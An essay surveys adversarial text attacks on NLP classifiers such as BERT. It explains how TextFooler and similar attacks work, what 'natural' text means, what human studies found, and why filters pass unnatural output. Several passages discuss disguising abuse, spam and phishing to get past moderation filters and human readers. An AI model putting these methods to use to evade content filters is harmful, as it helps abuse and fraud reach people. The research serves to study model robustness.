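# Text attacks that are natural by construction: how to design them and how to tell whether they succeed

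## How text attacks work and what "natural" can mean

A text attack rewrites an input so that a language-processing model gets it wrong while people still read it correctly. The model might sort film reviews into positive and negative, hold back spam or flag abusive posts. Researchers call it the victim model, and they call a successful rewrite an adversarial text. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) lists four reasons for building such texts: finding security weaknesses, measuring how a model copes with unfamiliar input, explaining its decisions, and producing extra training data.

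The idea came from image recognition, where research in 2013 showed that small, well-chosen changes to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, part of the documentation for the text-attack software library TextAttack, gives the example of a picture of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after changes no viewer can see. Any change to a text is visible, so an attacker can only look for changes that readers will accept or fail to suspect. Such changes are usually called "natural". Most attacks generate many rewrites and discard those that look wrong, while a smaller group of methods is designed to generate only natural text in the first place.

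### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports that a sentiment classifier labelled the film review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When an attack called TextFooler replaced "perfect" with "spotless", the classifier labelled the review negative with 100% confidence. The classifier used BERT, a language model from 2018. Logical Hacking (2025), which presents a newer attack named SCALA, reports that large language models fine-tuned for a task are still vulnerable to single-word changes.

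Morris and colleagues divide every attack into four parts.

- **The goal function** decides whether the attack has worked. For the review, any label other than "positive" will do. Where there are more than two labels, an attacker may want any wrong one (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Translation systems allow odder goals. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, describe an attack that changed "100°F" to "102°F" in an English sentence and thereby got "22°C" into the German output.
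- **The transformation** produces candidates. TextFooler looks up each word in an embedding, a table that gives every word a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. Plain embeddings also put "fast" near "slow", so TextFooler uses a "counter-fitted" one, which pushes synonyms together and opposites apart. Other attacks use a thesaurus, typing errors or look-alike characters.
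- **The search method** decides which candidates to try, and in what order. If each of the five words had fifty replacements, the review would have about 345 million versions. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, records how much the victim's confidence changes, and then replaces words starting with the most influential one, until the label flips. Other attacks keep several partial rewrites in play at once, or breed new candidates from pairs of old ones.
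- **The constraints** rule candidates out. TextFooler requires the new word to lie close to the old one in the embedding and to be the same part of speech, and the whole sentence to stay similar in meaning. "Spotless" passed all three tests.

How well the search works depends on what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker can see the victim's internal parameters and compute how its error, or loss $l$, responds to small changes in the numbers $x$ that represent the text. If a swap turns $x$ into $g(x)$, the product $\frac{\partial l}{\partial x}\cdot(g(x)-x)$ estimates how much the swap will raise the loss. One backward pass through the model is enough to rank many swaps, though the ranking is sometimes wrong because the estimate treats the loss as linear. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the victim's outputs. TextFooler's deletion trick still works if those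 outputs include confidence scores. If the victim returns only a label, the search is much harder because the attacker learns nothing from an attempt that fails to change the label.

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the victim errs. TextAttack gives an example with 200 film reviews and an attack that introduces typing errors. The victim misclassified 43 of the unaltered reviews, so the attack tried only the other 157 and succeeded on 128, a success rate of 81.5%. Accuracy on the whole set fell from 78.5% to 14.5%. These figures were produced without human readers, and an attacker can raise the success rate just by loosening the constraints.

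### Scoring text by probability and by similarity

Many constraints rely on a language model. Smith (2017), in *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0*, starts from the observation that most sequences of words are not good sentences, yet almost anything is possible. A language model handles this by assigning each sequence a probability, usually by predicting every word from the words before it and multiplying the results. Longer texts come out less probable whatever their quality, so researchers prefer perplexity, which inverts the probability and averages it over the $N$ words:

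$$\text{perplexity}(w_1 \dots w_N) = P(w_1 \dots w_N)^{-1/N}$$

Lower perplexity means that the model gives the words in a text higher probabilities on average. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives the five words of "Perfect performance by the actor" the probabilities 1/100, 1/20, 1/5, 1/2 and 1/10. Their product is 1 in 200,000, so the perplexity is the fifth root of 200,000, or about 11.5. This is equivalent to choosing among eleven or twelve equally likely words at each step. If "Spotless" replaces "Perfect", the first word is rarer and "performance" is less likely to follow it, so suppose those two probabilities fall to 1/1,000 and 1/100. The product drops to 1 in 10 million and the perplexity rises to about 25.

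The swap made the review fifty times less probable and more than doubled its perplexity. In a review of 100 words, the same drop in probability would raise perplexity by only 4%. A perplexity limit that catches a strange word in a headline may therefore miss the same word in a long email.

Perplexity can also fall when text becomes less natural. Chen and colleagues built a deliberately crude attack, ROCKET, which misspells words and adds distracting ones. On a set of hateful tweets, it added about 45 grammar errors per text, but perplexity fell by 98%. They suspect this is because the language model's training data contained a lot of informal writing. A simpler explanation, given their settings, may be that ROCKET appends 180 copies of the word "peace" to abusive posts, and after the first few copies the next one is very easy to predict.

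Sentence-similarity scores measure something else, namely whether two texts mean roughly the same. An encoder, itself a trained model, turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. An attack sets a threshold and rejects any candidate that scores below it. The score compares the adversarial text with the original, so it gives no direct evidence that anyone would have written either of them.

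### A test on candidates or a property of their source

Either the constraints or the transformation can make an attack natural. Roth and colleagues describe using constraints as the standard approach, in which an attack generates a set of candidates and then filters it. For the film review, a thesaurus might offer "spotless", "complete", "unblemished" and "consummate" for "perfect", and a grammar checker or a perplexity limit would then reject some of them. The thesaurus doesn't record how people talk about acting, so removing unnatural substitutes is left entirely to the filter.

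The other route is to get candidates from a language model. The attacker blanks out "perfect" and the model fills the gap, perhaps with "great", "brilliant" or "fine", which people do use before "performance". Roth and colleagues judge such replacements better on the whole, because the model takes the surrounding words into account and seldom produces rare words, which tend to look suspicious. The model may also produce "terrible", which fits the gap just as well but reverses the sentiment.

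An attack is natural by construction when all its candidates come from a source meant to yield only natural text, though the source can fail to do so. This source, called the reference distribution, can be a language model or a collection of human writing. Many attacks mix this approach with filtering. BERT-Attack and BAE, both from 2020, take replacement words from a language model and then filter them by sentence similarity. An earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues takes its words from an embedding and uses a language model as the filter. An attack is therefore not natural by construction just because it uses a language model.

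### Five things that "natural" can mean

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) counts an attack as successful only if the adversarial text reaches the attack's goal and meets every constraint the attacker has adopted. The paper sorts the possible constraints into four categories, illustrated with examples that start from Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

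- **Semantics**: the meaning stays the same. "A winter's day" breaks this.
- **Grammaticality**: the change does not make the grammar worse. "Shall I compares thee" breaks this.
- **Overlap**: the two texts share most of their characters. Heavy misspelling, such as "5umm3r's", breaks this.
- **Non-suspicion**: the text appears unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar but mixes two periods of English, so a reader may suspect tampering.

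Grammaticality and non-suspicion are both aspects of naturalness, but a text can have one without the other. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 readers texts from nine attacks and asked separately about suspicion, grammar, clarity of meaning, and whether readers could point to the altered words. Adding fluency, which most automatic measures are meant to capture, and likeness to human writing gives five senses that "natural" might have. The variants of the film review below are invented.

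| Sense | Question for the judge | A version of the review that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | Does it follow the rules of grammar? | Perfect performance by a actor |
| Fluency | Does it read well as language, whoever wrote it? | Performance of perfectness by the actor |
| Clear meaning | Can a reader tell what it says? | Perfect altitude by the actor |
| Absence of suspicion | Does it look free of alteration by a computer? | Unblemished performance by yon actor |
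| Likeness to human writing | Would readers take it for ordinary writing by a person? | The actor delivers a truly captivating performance that resonates on every level |

The last entry matters most for attacks that use modern language models. It is grammatical, its meaning is plain, and no word looks swapped, but many readers would still guess that a machine wrote it. Whether it counts as natural depends on what readers are asked. Dyrmishi and colleagues define naturalness as the perception that a human produced the text, but their questionnaire offered two answers, "written by a human" and "computer-altered", and explained the second as text in which a program had replaced some words. Neither answer fits prose written entirely by a machine. A reader who sees no replaced words could well tick "human", which would show that the text seemed unaltered but not that it seemed to be a human's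 work. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, a later essay on the same research, acknowledges that the study predates the surge in large language models, whose fluent output may look far less suspicious.

Text that seems fluent to people can still carry statistical traces that a detector picks up. Morris and colleagues cite GROVER, a 2019 text generator that could also tell its own news articles from human ones with high accuracy.

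Human writing does not always pass these tests either. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2024) reprints some of the yes-or-no votes from the study by Morris and colleagues, in which ten judges voted on each sentence. Five of the ten thought an untouched review that called a film "a formula family tearjerker" had been altered. In another review, TextFooler had changed "something really rather special" to "something really rather singular", and nine of the ten judges thought a human had written the result, the same number as for the original. Votes on adversarial texts are therefore hard to interpret without votes on genuine texts from the same source.

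### Validity is a separate requirement

An adversarial text is valid if people still give it the label that the attack assumes is true. "Terrible performance by the actor" is natural in all five senses, but it is not valid if the attack assumes it is positive. A victim that calls it negative is right, so the attack has achieved nothing. "Prefect perfomance by teh actor" is valid but unnatural, since anyone can see that it is praise and that it is careless.

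Synonym attacks produce invalid texts in practice. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the attack counted as a success because the label changed.

Valid attacks usually preserve meaning, but validity depends on the task. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Chen and colleagues define validity by what the attacker wants to get across. An adversarial version of an abusive post has to remain abusive, but changes to the rest of the post don't matter. Similarly, an attack on a sentiment classifier could change which actor a review praises and still be valid, although a sentence-similarity filter might reject it.

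### Does the attacker need natural text at all?

Most early work assumed that a serious attack should go unnoticed. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) held that practical attacks must make changes that are "unperceivable" and preserve grammar and meaning. It accepted invalid words and broken syntax only when the goal was to make the victim model more robust through training. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) took nearly the opposite view of what is practical. It argued that spammers and social media users rarely have the model access that a clever synonym attack requires, so plausible attacks are simple misspellings, limited only by what human readers can still decipher.

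Chen and colleagues turned this into a general argument. Someone who wants to get an insult past a filter also wants readers to understand it, and neither aim requires hiding the disguise from readers. They therefore rank fooling the detector, keeping the malicious meaning and using few queries above small edits and good prose. They compare two ways of disguising the same swearing. A real-world trick puts a space inside a swear word and adds "peace peace peace" at the end, while a published synonym attack turned the swearing into "the bally topographic".

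Their experiments give the argument some support. Against a BERT classifier that returned only labels, ROCKET succeeded on 72.4% of hateful tweets with an average of 18.5 queries, while TextFooler succeeded on 10.4% with about 78. Annotators scored how well the abusive meaning survived on a scale from 0 to 2. ROCKET averaged 1.98, TextFooler 0.87, and BERT-Attack, which takes its replacements from a language model, 0.35. On several other datasets, BERT-Attack had a higher success rate than ROCKET but needed more queries, and hardly any attack worked against the spam filters. The experiments also covered only one victim model and did not include asking readers whether ROCKET's output would persuade them of anything.

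Others reply that a phishing email has to get past the filter and then persuade its recipient to click. Tonni and colleagues note that standard security advice tells people to look for errors and other signs of poor writing. They add that fake reviews fail if shoppers dismiss them as computer-made. Dyrmishi and colleagues make the same case for fake news. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks* gives three versions of a lottery scam: a garbled one that anybody would dismiss, a clumsy one beginning "You have win the lottery", and a clean one that might work. Chen and colleagues had granted much of this, writing that spam and fake news do better when they are fluent and look natural. They were willing to sacrifice quality only where it conflicts with the other goals.

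Both sides use hate speech as an example. Chen and colleagues have the better argument there, at least when the abuse targets the reader, because an insult with an obvious typo is still an insult. Such an attack must still be valid, but it mostly doesn't need to avoid suspicion. It does if a human moderator checks posts, because a visible disguise then gives the sender away. Tonni and colleagues distinguish imperceptibility from non-suspicion, two requirements that the word "imperceptible" tends to blur. A change is imperceptible if someone who compares the two versions side by side cannot find it, which is close to impossible with text. Non-suspicion requires only that someone who sees the altered version alone doesn't suspect a change. A phishing email needs only non-suspicion, since its recipient never sees the original.

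Researchers have not settled on either position since. *Q-FAKER* (2025) tests its attack on the security tasks that Chen and colleagues assembled, but measures quality by sentence similarity, perplexity and added grammar errors. *Logical Hacking* still presents imperceptible edits as the aim.

Someone designing an attack first has to decide who will read the text and what would make that person suspicious. Morris and colleagues mention people who download a pirated PDF, knowing that someone has altered it but not caring as long as the content is intact. For these readers, clear meaning is enough. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker also needs correct grammar, because a teacher may read it. A phisher needs an email that matches what the supposed sender would write. A developer who wants to know whether a product will fail on ordinary customers needs texts that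 resemble what customers actually type, including typing errors.

The setting matters as much as the reader. Morris and colleagues observe that a sentence that goes unnoticed in a kindergartner's homework might look suspicious in an academic paper. On a site full of hasty amateur reviews, "Prefect performance by the actor" looks like an ordinary typo, and "Spotless performance by the actor" may be the version that makes people pause. In a newspaper, the typo would probably be more suspicious.

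## What happens when unnatural text is filtered out afterwards

TextFooler (2019) is the most useful filtering attack to examine because at least five groups of researchers have shown its output to human readers.

### TextFooler step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler for black-box access with confidence scores. Its deletion trick gives each word $w$ of a text $X$ with the correct label $Y$ an importance score, which is the fall in the victim's confidence $F_Y$ when that word is missing:

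$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

If deleting a word changes the label, the word's score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label. For example, if deleting "perfect" from "Perfect performance by the actor" cuts the victim's confidence from 99% to 60%, while deleting "actor" cuts it only to 98%, then "perfect" scores 0.39 and "actor" scores 0.01, so the attack tries to replace "perfect" first. It leaves "by" and "the" alone because replacing such words often makes the sentence ungrammatical.

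For each word, in order of rank, the attack then does the following.

1. It takes the 50 nearest words in the embedding and drops any whose cosine similarity to the original word is below 0.7.
2. It drops words that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining word into the text and drops those that push the sentence-similarity score below a threshold.
4. It queries the victim with every surviving version. If any of them flips the label, the attack keeps the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the word that lowers the victim's confidence most, provided that this improves on the current text, and moves on to the next word.

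On one-sentence film reviews, this procedure cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing 16.7% of the words. When Jin and colleagues switched off the sentence filter, accuracy fell to 6.2%, so the filter had stopped only about one attack in twenty. It did remove some very odd words. For example, "very expressive" became "very diction" without the filter and "very affective" with it.

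TextFooler's released code is looser than its published description. The developers of TextAttack, who rebuilt the attack for their library, found that the code sets the minimum word similarity at 0.5 instead of 0.7 and lets nouns replace verbs. Their version also skips the sentence check for texts shorter than 15 words, such as the review "A grating, emaciated flick", which TextFooler turned into "A grates, lanky flick".

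The programmers mistakenly left out a division by π, which made the filter stricter by limiting the angle between two sentence vectors to about 29 degrees instead of 90. But the filter compares each new version with the previous one, not with the original, so three swaps at the full limit could in principle move a text 86 degrees from the original, a cosine similarity of almost zero.

### What readers made of the output

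Jin and colleagues ran a small human study, with two judges per task, and got encouraging results. On film reviews, the judges scored the grammar of the adversarial texts at 4.01 out of 5, against 4.22 for the originals. Their labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time, and they rated the similarity of meaning at 0.91 out of 1. Jin and colleagues also report some bad outputs, such as "One man testify the ransom money to the other", in which "testify" replaced "shows".

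A year later, Morris and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge the outputs of TextFooler and of Alzantot's attack, which they call GeneticAttack. They took 100 successful texts for each combination of attack and dataset, and collected ten answers per text. They asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning instead of whether the two sentences were "similar", because people tend to call sentences similar if most of the words match, even when the meaning differs. On a scale where 4 means "agree", TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

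LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of GeneticAttack's, or 38% overall. Many were errors that people hardly ever make. Across 3,115 outputs, errors like "can't compares" rose from 25 in the original text to 328 in the altered text, and plurals after "a" rose from 20 to 294.

They tested suspicion only on film reviews that TextFooler had altered, mixed with an equal number of genuine ones. Workers said a review was computer-altered in 570 of 1,000 judgements of the altered reviews and 186 of 1,000 judgements of the genuine ones.

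The largest test is a survey of 378 readers by Dyrmishi and colleagues. They ran the nine attacks on two datasets of film reviews and one of Yelp reviews, producing 25,283 texts that fooled a classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. From these they drew a sample of texts no longer than 50 words. They recruited 200 of the readers through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and the rest through university networks, LinkedIn and similar channels. The questionnaire had three parts.

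- In the first part, participants saw five adversarial and five original texts, one at a time and never two versions of the same text. They gave each a positive or negative label and answered the questions about grammar, clarity and suspicion. Those who answered "computer-altered" then marked the words they suspected.
- In the second part, they saw four more adversarial texts, learned how many words had changed in each, and picked out that number of words.
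- In the third part, they saw the same four texts beside the originals and judged whether the changes had added grammar errors or altered the meaning.

Participants suspected 60.33% of the adversarial texts and 21.43% of the originals. They correctly labelled 71.86% of the adversarial texts and 88.78% of the originals. So at most 40% of the adversarial texts were both unsuspected and correctly labelled. Results varied widely between attacks.

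| Attack | Kind of attack | Suspected (%) | Correctly labelled (%) | Clarity (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | evolutionary search | 46.5 | 84.2 | 3.06 |
| BAE | words from a language model | 50.6 | 55.4 | 2.64 |
| CLARE | words from a language model | 55.9 | 55.4 | 2.88 |
| IGA | evolutionary search | 59.1 | 87.5 | 2.70 |
| TextFooler | greedy search | 61.5 | 85.9 | 2.72 |
| BERT-Attack | words from a language model | 63.9 | 71.1 | 2.40 |
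| Kuleshov | greedy search | 63.9 | 86.8 | 2.71 |
| PWWS | greedy search | 65.5 | 74.8 | 2.26 |
| PSO | evolutionary search | 68.5 | 63.5 | 2.34 |
| Original texts | none | 21.4 | 88.8 | 3.44 |

BAE and CLARE did fairly well on suspicion, but their labels were little better than chance. A language model may propose swaps like "terrible" for "perfect", which would explain this. FGA looks like the best of the nine, but the comparison favours it because suspicion rises with the number of changed words. FGA and IGA never change more than 20% of the words, while 149 of the 192 judgements on TextFooler concerned texts with more than 20% changed.

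The researchers deliberately spread their sample across lightly and heavily altered texts, so their overall figure might also be higher than it would be for the texts these attacks usually produce. The difference seems small, at least for TextFooler. Morris and colleagues sampled its ordinary output and found 57% suspected, close to the 61.5% in the larger survey.

Participants were much more likely to suspect adversarial texts whose meaning they found unclear. They suspected 86.8% of the texts they called "not clear" and 25.5% of those they called "very clear". In the texts they suspected, they marked 45.28% of the changed words, and 52.38% when they knew how many there were.

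Dyrmishi and colleagues may have swapped the two answers to their question about grammar. They conclude that grammar errors do not make people more suspicious, because 44.6% of the texts they count as having errors drew suspicion, against 73.0% of those they count as error-free. But the question was whether the text "respects" grammar rules, so "yes" should mean that it has no errors. If the analysis did swap the answers, the result reverses, and grammar errors are associated with more suspicion. A swap would also explain why CLARE appears to have the most errors when its texts are read alone and the fewest when they are read beside the originals, while BERT-Attack shows the opposite pattern.

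Other studies have found filtered text to be more natural. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of 50 TextFooler outputs based on short Yelp reviews. Raters called 74% of them natural, compared with 72% of untouched reviews. However, the attack was mild. It capped the number of changed words, and the victim model still classified about 74% of all reviews correctly. Raters also judged that only 69% of the outputs kept their sentiment, compared with 86% of the untouched reviews, so some of the natural outputs were not valid.

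Word swaps are probably also harder to notice in a long text than in a 20-word film review. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks on language models that review academic papers, and found that synonym swaps in full-length papers were difficult to spot even for readers who knew to expect tampering.

The nine attacks in the large survey date from 2018 to 2021, but they are still in use. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents a new word-substitution attack, GAversary, and compares it with BAE and A2T, an attack from 2021. Some of GAversary's swaps are subtle, such as "Senate" for "Congress" in a news item.

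### Tightening the thresholds

One remedy is to make the filters stricter, as Morris and colleagues did in an attack called TFAdjusted. It searches the way TextFooler does but uses thresholds that match human judgement. They first asked people whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to set the minimum word similarity at 0.9. They then generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.98, raters agreed on average that the texts preserved the original meaning. The similarity scores came from a different encoder than TextFooler's, so the two attacks' sentence thresholds are not comparable. They also rejected every candidate in which LanguageTool found a new error.

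| Dataset | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Meaning preserved before (1–5) | Meaning preserved after (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| One-sentence film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 94.5 | 7.2 | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI (the same task, more varied text) | 95.1 | 14.8 | not rated | not rated |

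Attack success fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. In a random sample of ten film reviews, TextFooler flipped the label of nine, and TFAdjusted, the stricter version, flipped one. In that review, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens", while TFAdjusted changed it to "some clever traits".

When judges sorted a mix of real reviews and these altered ones, they were right 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2% but still above the 50% expected from guessing. If they suspected the same share of real reviews as before, they still suspected about 36% of the altered ones, nearly twice the rate for real reviews.

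Part of the drop comes from losing good texts, because a threshold strict enough to stop most bad swaps also stops some natural attacks that would have worked. The researchers' other tests show where the losses came from. On the one-sentence reviews, removing the word-similarity limit raised success from 10.6% to 52.9%, and removing the sentence limit raised it to 28.7%. Removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%, so the other two filters had already blocked most of what the checker would have caught. There were few acceptable candidates to find, so a more thorough search hardly helped. With the same filters, GeneticAttack's search succeeded 12.0% of the time and needed about 160 times as many queries.

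Whether a 10% success rate is a failure depends on the purpose. A developer who wants examples of a model's mistakes can run a strict filter over many inputs and accept a low yield. From 9,595 film reviews, TFAdjusted still produced 825 adversarial texts, compared with TextFooler's 7,382. A method that usually finds nothing is much less useful to a phisher with one particular email to send.

### Why a good filter can still pass mostly bad text

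One cause of these results is that when most candidates are unnatural, even a fairly accurate filter can pass more unnatural text than natural text. Suppose that 10% of the candidates are natural, and that a filter passes 90% of the natural ones and 20% of the unnatural ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 90 of the 100 natural ones pass, and so do 180 of the 900 unnatural ones. Only a third of the 270 that pass are natural, even though the filter classifies 81% of the candidates correctly.

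In general, if a share $b$ of the candidates is natural, and the filter passes a share $p$ of the natural ones and $q$ of the unnatural ones, then

$$\text{natural share of what passes} = \frac{bp}{bp + (1-b)q}$$

To raise the natural share to 90% in this example without rejecting more natural text, the filter would have to pass only about 1.1% of the unnatural candidates instead of 20%. Alternatively, the same mediocre filter would be enough if more of the candidates were natural to begin with. If 80% of them were, about 95% of the text that passed the filter would be natural.

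The figures are invented, but the situation is realistic. An embedding supplies 50 neighbours for a word, and for most words in most sentences only a few of them fit. A designer should look at a sample of raw candidates before choosing a filter, because a filter's accuracy on a standard benchmark is of little use without the value of $b$.

The calculation also overstates the share of natural text in the output, because the attack keeps only the survivors that fool the victim, and a victim trained on ordinary text may well err more often on strange text. If it errs on 10% of the natural survivors and 30% of the unnatural ones, the attack ends up with 9 natural texts and 54 unnatural ones, or one natural text in seven.

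### Search finds the filter's own mistakes

The second cause is that many filters are themselves trained models, with the same kind of weaknesses as the victim. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, points out that an attack of this type accepts a new text $x'$ when two conditions hold together:

$$F(x') \neq F(x) \quad \text{and} \quad S(x, x') \geq \varepsilon$$

Here $F$ is the victim model, $S$ the similarity model and $\varepsilon$ the threshold. A text can satisfy both conditions in two ways. In the first, the text keeps its original meaning and the victim is wrong. In the second, the meaning has changed, so the victim is right to change its answer and the similarity model is wrong. Morris calls a text that fools the similarity model a second-order adversarial example. The usual success rate counts both cases as errors by the victim.

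In one of the paper's examples, the victim classifies whether a sentence follows from a statement about two bearded men sitting side by side. "Two men are sitting down" does follow. The altered sentence, "Two women are standing down", contradicts the statement, and the victim correctly labeled it a contradiction. The similarity score was still high enough to pass, so an ordinary attack would have recorded a success.

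The more candidates an attack tries, the more of the filter's mistakes it will find, even if it isn't designed to look for them. An attack that tries 50 replacements for each of ten words makes 500 candidates. If nearly all of them are bad and the filter wrongly passes 1% of the bad ones, about five get through. Any that reverse the text's meaning can easily change the victim model's label.

Morris attacked two similarity models directly to see how easily they could be fooled. The attack replaced at least three words with their opposites, so that the meaning almost certainly changed, and searched for versions that still scored as similar to the original. It used the language model GPT-2 to exclude words that were too unlikely in context. In one film review, "please" became "displease", "love" became "hate" and "young" became "old".

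The results partly support filtering. At any given threshold, an ordinary synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris takes this as a sign that most adversarial texts reveal real errors by the victim model. That inference is loose, because no human checked the synonym attack's successes and the two attacks searched different sets of words. The gap does suggest that a decent similarity model is harder to fool than the classifiers under attack.

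The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, was a better filter than BERTScore in all nine combinations of dataset and victim model, even though BERTScore matches human judgments of machine translation quality more closely. So a score that works well on ordinary text may still be a poor filter for text produced by an adversarial search.

Filters for naturalness can fail too. Xu and colleagues tried a BERT model trained to predict whether sentences are acceptable English, but it rated the word salad from one crude attack as very acceptable. The attack wasn't designed to exploit the acceptability model, so its output was probably too unlike the sentences in the model's training data. Xu and colleagues switched to scores based on a language model's probabilities, which agreed better with human raters.

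They also saw quality fall as attacks became stronger. HotFlip, a white-box attack, chooses the word replacements that most increase the victim model's loss. Raters called 62% of its outputs natural when it cut the model's accuracy from 96.8% to 92.5%, but only 48% when it cut accuracy to 75.3%. An attack's success rate and naturalness score therefore need to come from the same run.

### A filter trained on readers' suspicion

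An attacker may care about whether readers get suspicious, which similarity and grammar scores measure only indirectly. Tonni and colleagues built a filter for suspicion itself. They had collected ratings of original and altered film reviews on a scale from 1, very confident that a human wrote the text unaided, to 5, very confident that a computer altered it, and they used these to train a predictor that averages two models. One is a BERT model that reads the text, and the other uses 322 numerical features, including grammar checks, the output of detectors for adversarial text and a suspicion score from GPT-4.

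On 315 held-out sentences, the predictions correlated at 0.515 with the human ratings, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Some of the rest is noise that no predictor could capture, since raters often disagreed about the same sentence. The correlation was 0.37 on TextFooler's outputs alone and 0.15 on BAE's alone.

Tonni and colleagues then added the predictor to TextFooler as another filter, which rejected any candidate with a predicted score above 2.5. They tested it on TextFooler's worst-scoring outputs, 61 texts that scored above that limit. For 42 of them, the attack found a version with a lower score. The researchers then excluded cases in which the altered text scored implausibly better than the human original, which left 23 pairs.

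Five people compared the two versions in each pair and chose the one that seemed more likely to be written by a human. The majority chose the filtered version in 18 of the 23 pairs, which would be unlikely if the filter made no difference (p = 0.0106). In a separate survey, the average suspicion rating was 2.26 for filtered texts and 2.61 for unfiltered texts.

In the best case, TextFooler had changed "the skirmishes for power" in a review to "the intermingled for power". With the filter in place, the attack produced "the struggles for power", which all five judges preferred. The filter failed on another review, which called some action scenes "boring". TextFooler had replaced this word with "uninspiring", while the filtered attack chose the ungrammatical "tedium". The judges preferred "uninspiring" by three votes to two, but the predictor scored the "tedium" version better than the human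 original, so the search had found a mistake in the new filter, as it does with the old ones.

This is good evidence that a suspicion filter can improve an attack's worst outputs, even when the predictor's correlation is modest. However, the way the pairs were selected limits how far the result generalizes. Each pair came from texts whose predicted scores left plenty of room for improvement, and the researchers had already removed cases in which the score looked wrong. An attacker could do the same, since the attacker also has the original, but would then have no filtered text for most of the 61 reviews.

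The judges also compared two altered texts, so their preference does not show that they would have mistaken the winner for unaltered human writing. The ratings are better evidence of that. In the earlier survey, TextFooler's outputs averaged 2.24 overall and genuine reviews averaged 2.05. The filter brought some of TextFooler's most suspicious texts to about the level of its ordinary ones.

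## What building naturalness in can and cannot guarantee

In its simplest form, an attack that is natural by construction has two steps.

1. Draw a text $x$ from the reference distribution $p$, for example a language model that rewrites film reviews.
2. Query the victim model. If it errs, keep the text. Otherwise discard it and draw again.

So the attack still filters its samples, but for success against the victim instead of naturalness. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that discarding unwanted samples and drawing again is rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from part of a distribution. If $S$ is the set of texts that fool the victim, the attack outputs each text $x$ in $S$ with probability $p(x)/p(S)$ and every other text with probability zero. It never outputs a text that $p$ could not produce, but it can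 greatly change how often unnatural texts appear.

The bounds below are elementary reasoning about this procedure, not published results on text attacks.

### How much unnatural text selection can let through

Let $A$ be the set of unnatural texts, in whichever sense matters to the designer. The share of unnatural text in the output is

$$p(A \mid S) = \frac{p(A \cap S)}{p(S)} \le \frac{p(A)}{p(S)}$$

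Suppose 2% of the source's texts are unnatural and 5% of its texts fool the victim. Out of 10,000 draws, 200 are unnatural and 500 succeed. If all 200 unnatural texts are among the 500 that succeed, 40% of the attack's output is unnatural.

That is the worst case. If unnatural texts fool the victim as often as other texts do, 10 of the 500 are unnatural, the same 2% as in the source. If the victim errs on 30% of the unnatural texts, 60 of the 500 are unnatural, or 12%. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for the filter, with the victim in the filter's place.

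The bound is loosest against a strong victim, because $p(S)$ is small. At a success rate of 2% per draw, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), a study of image classifiers, helps explain why such a low rate is likely. It describes adversarial images that belong to the true data distribution as "merely generalization errors", and these became rarer as the classifiers were trained on more images. Similarly, an attack that draws genuine, correctly labelled reviews finds only the victim's ordinary mistakes, and a better victim makes fewer of them.

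A high attack success rate does not mean that $p(S)$ is high. An attack that succeeds on 5% of draws and can draw 60 times per input will succeed on about 95% of inputs. Anyone judging a claim of naturalness therefore needs to know how many draws the attack made.

The bound is also no help if $A$ means "texts that readers suspect". The 378 readers in the survey suspected 21% of untouched reviews. If readers suspect at least 21% of a source's texts, the bound exceeds 100% whenever fewer than 21% of draws succeed.

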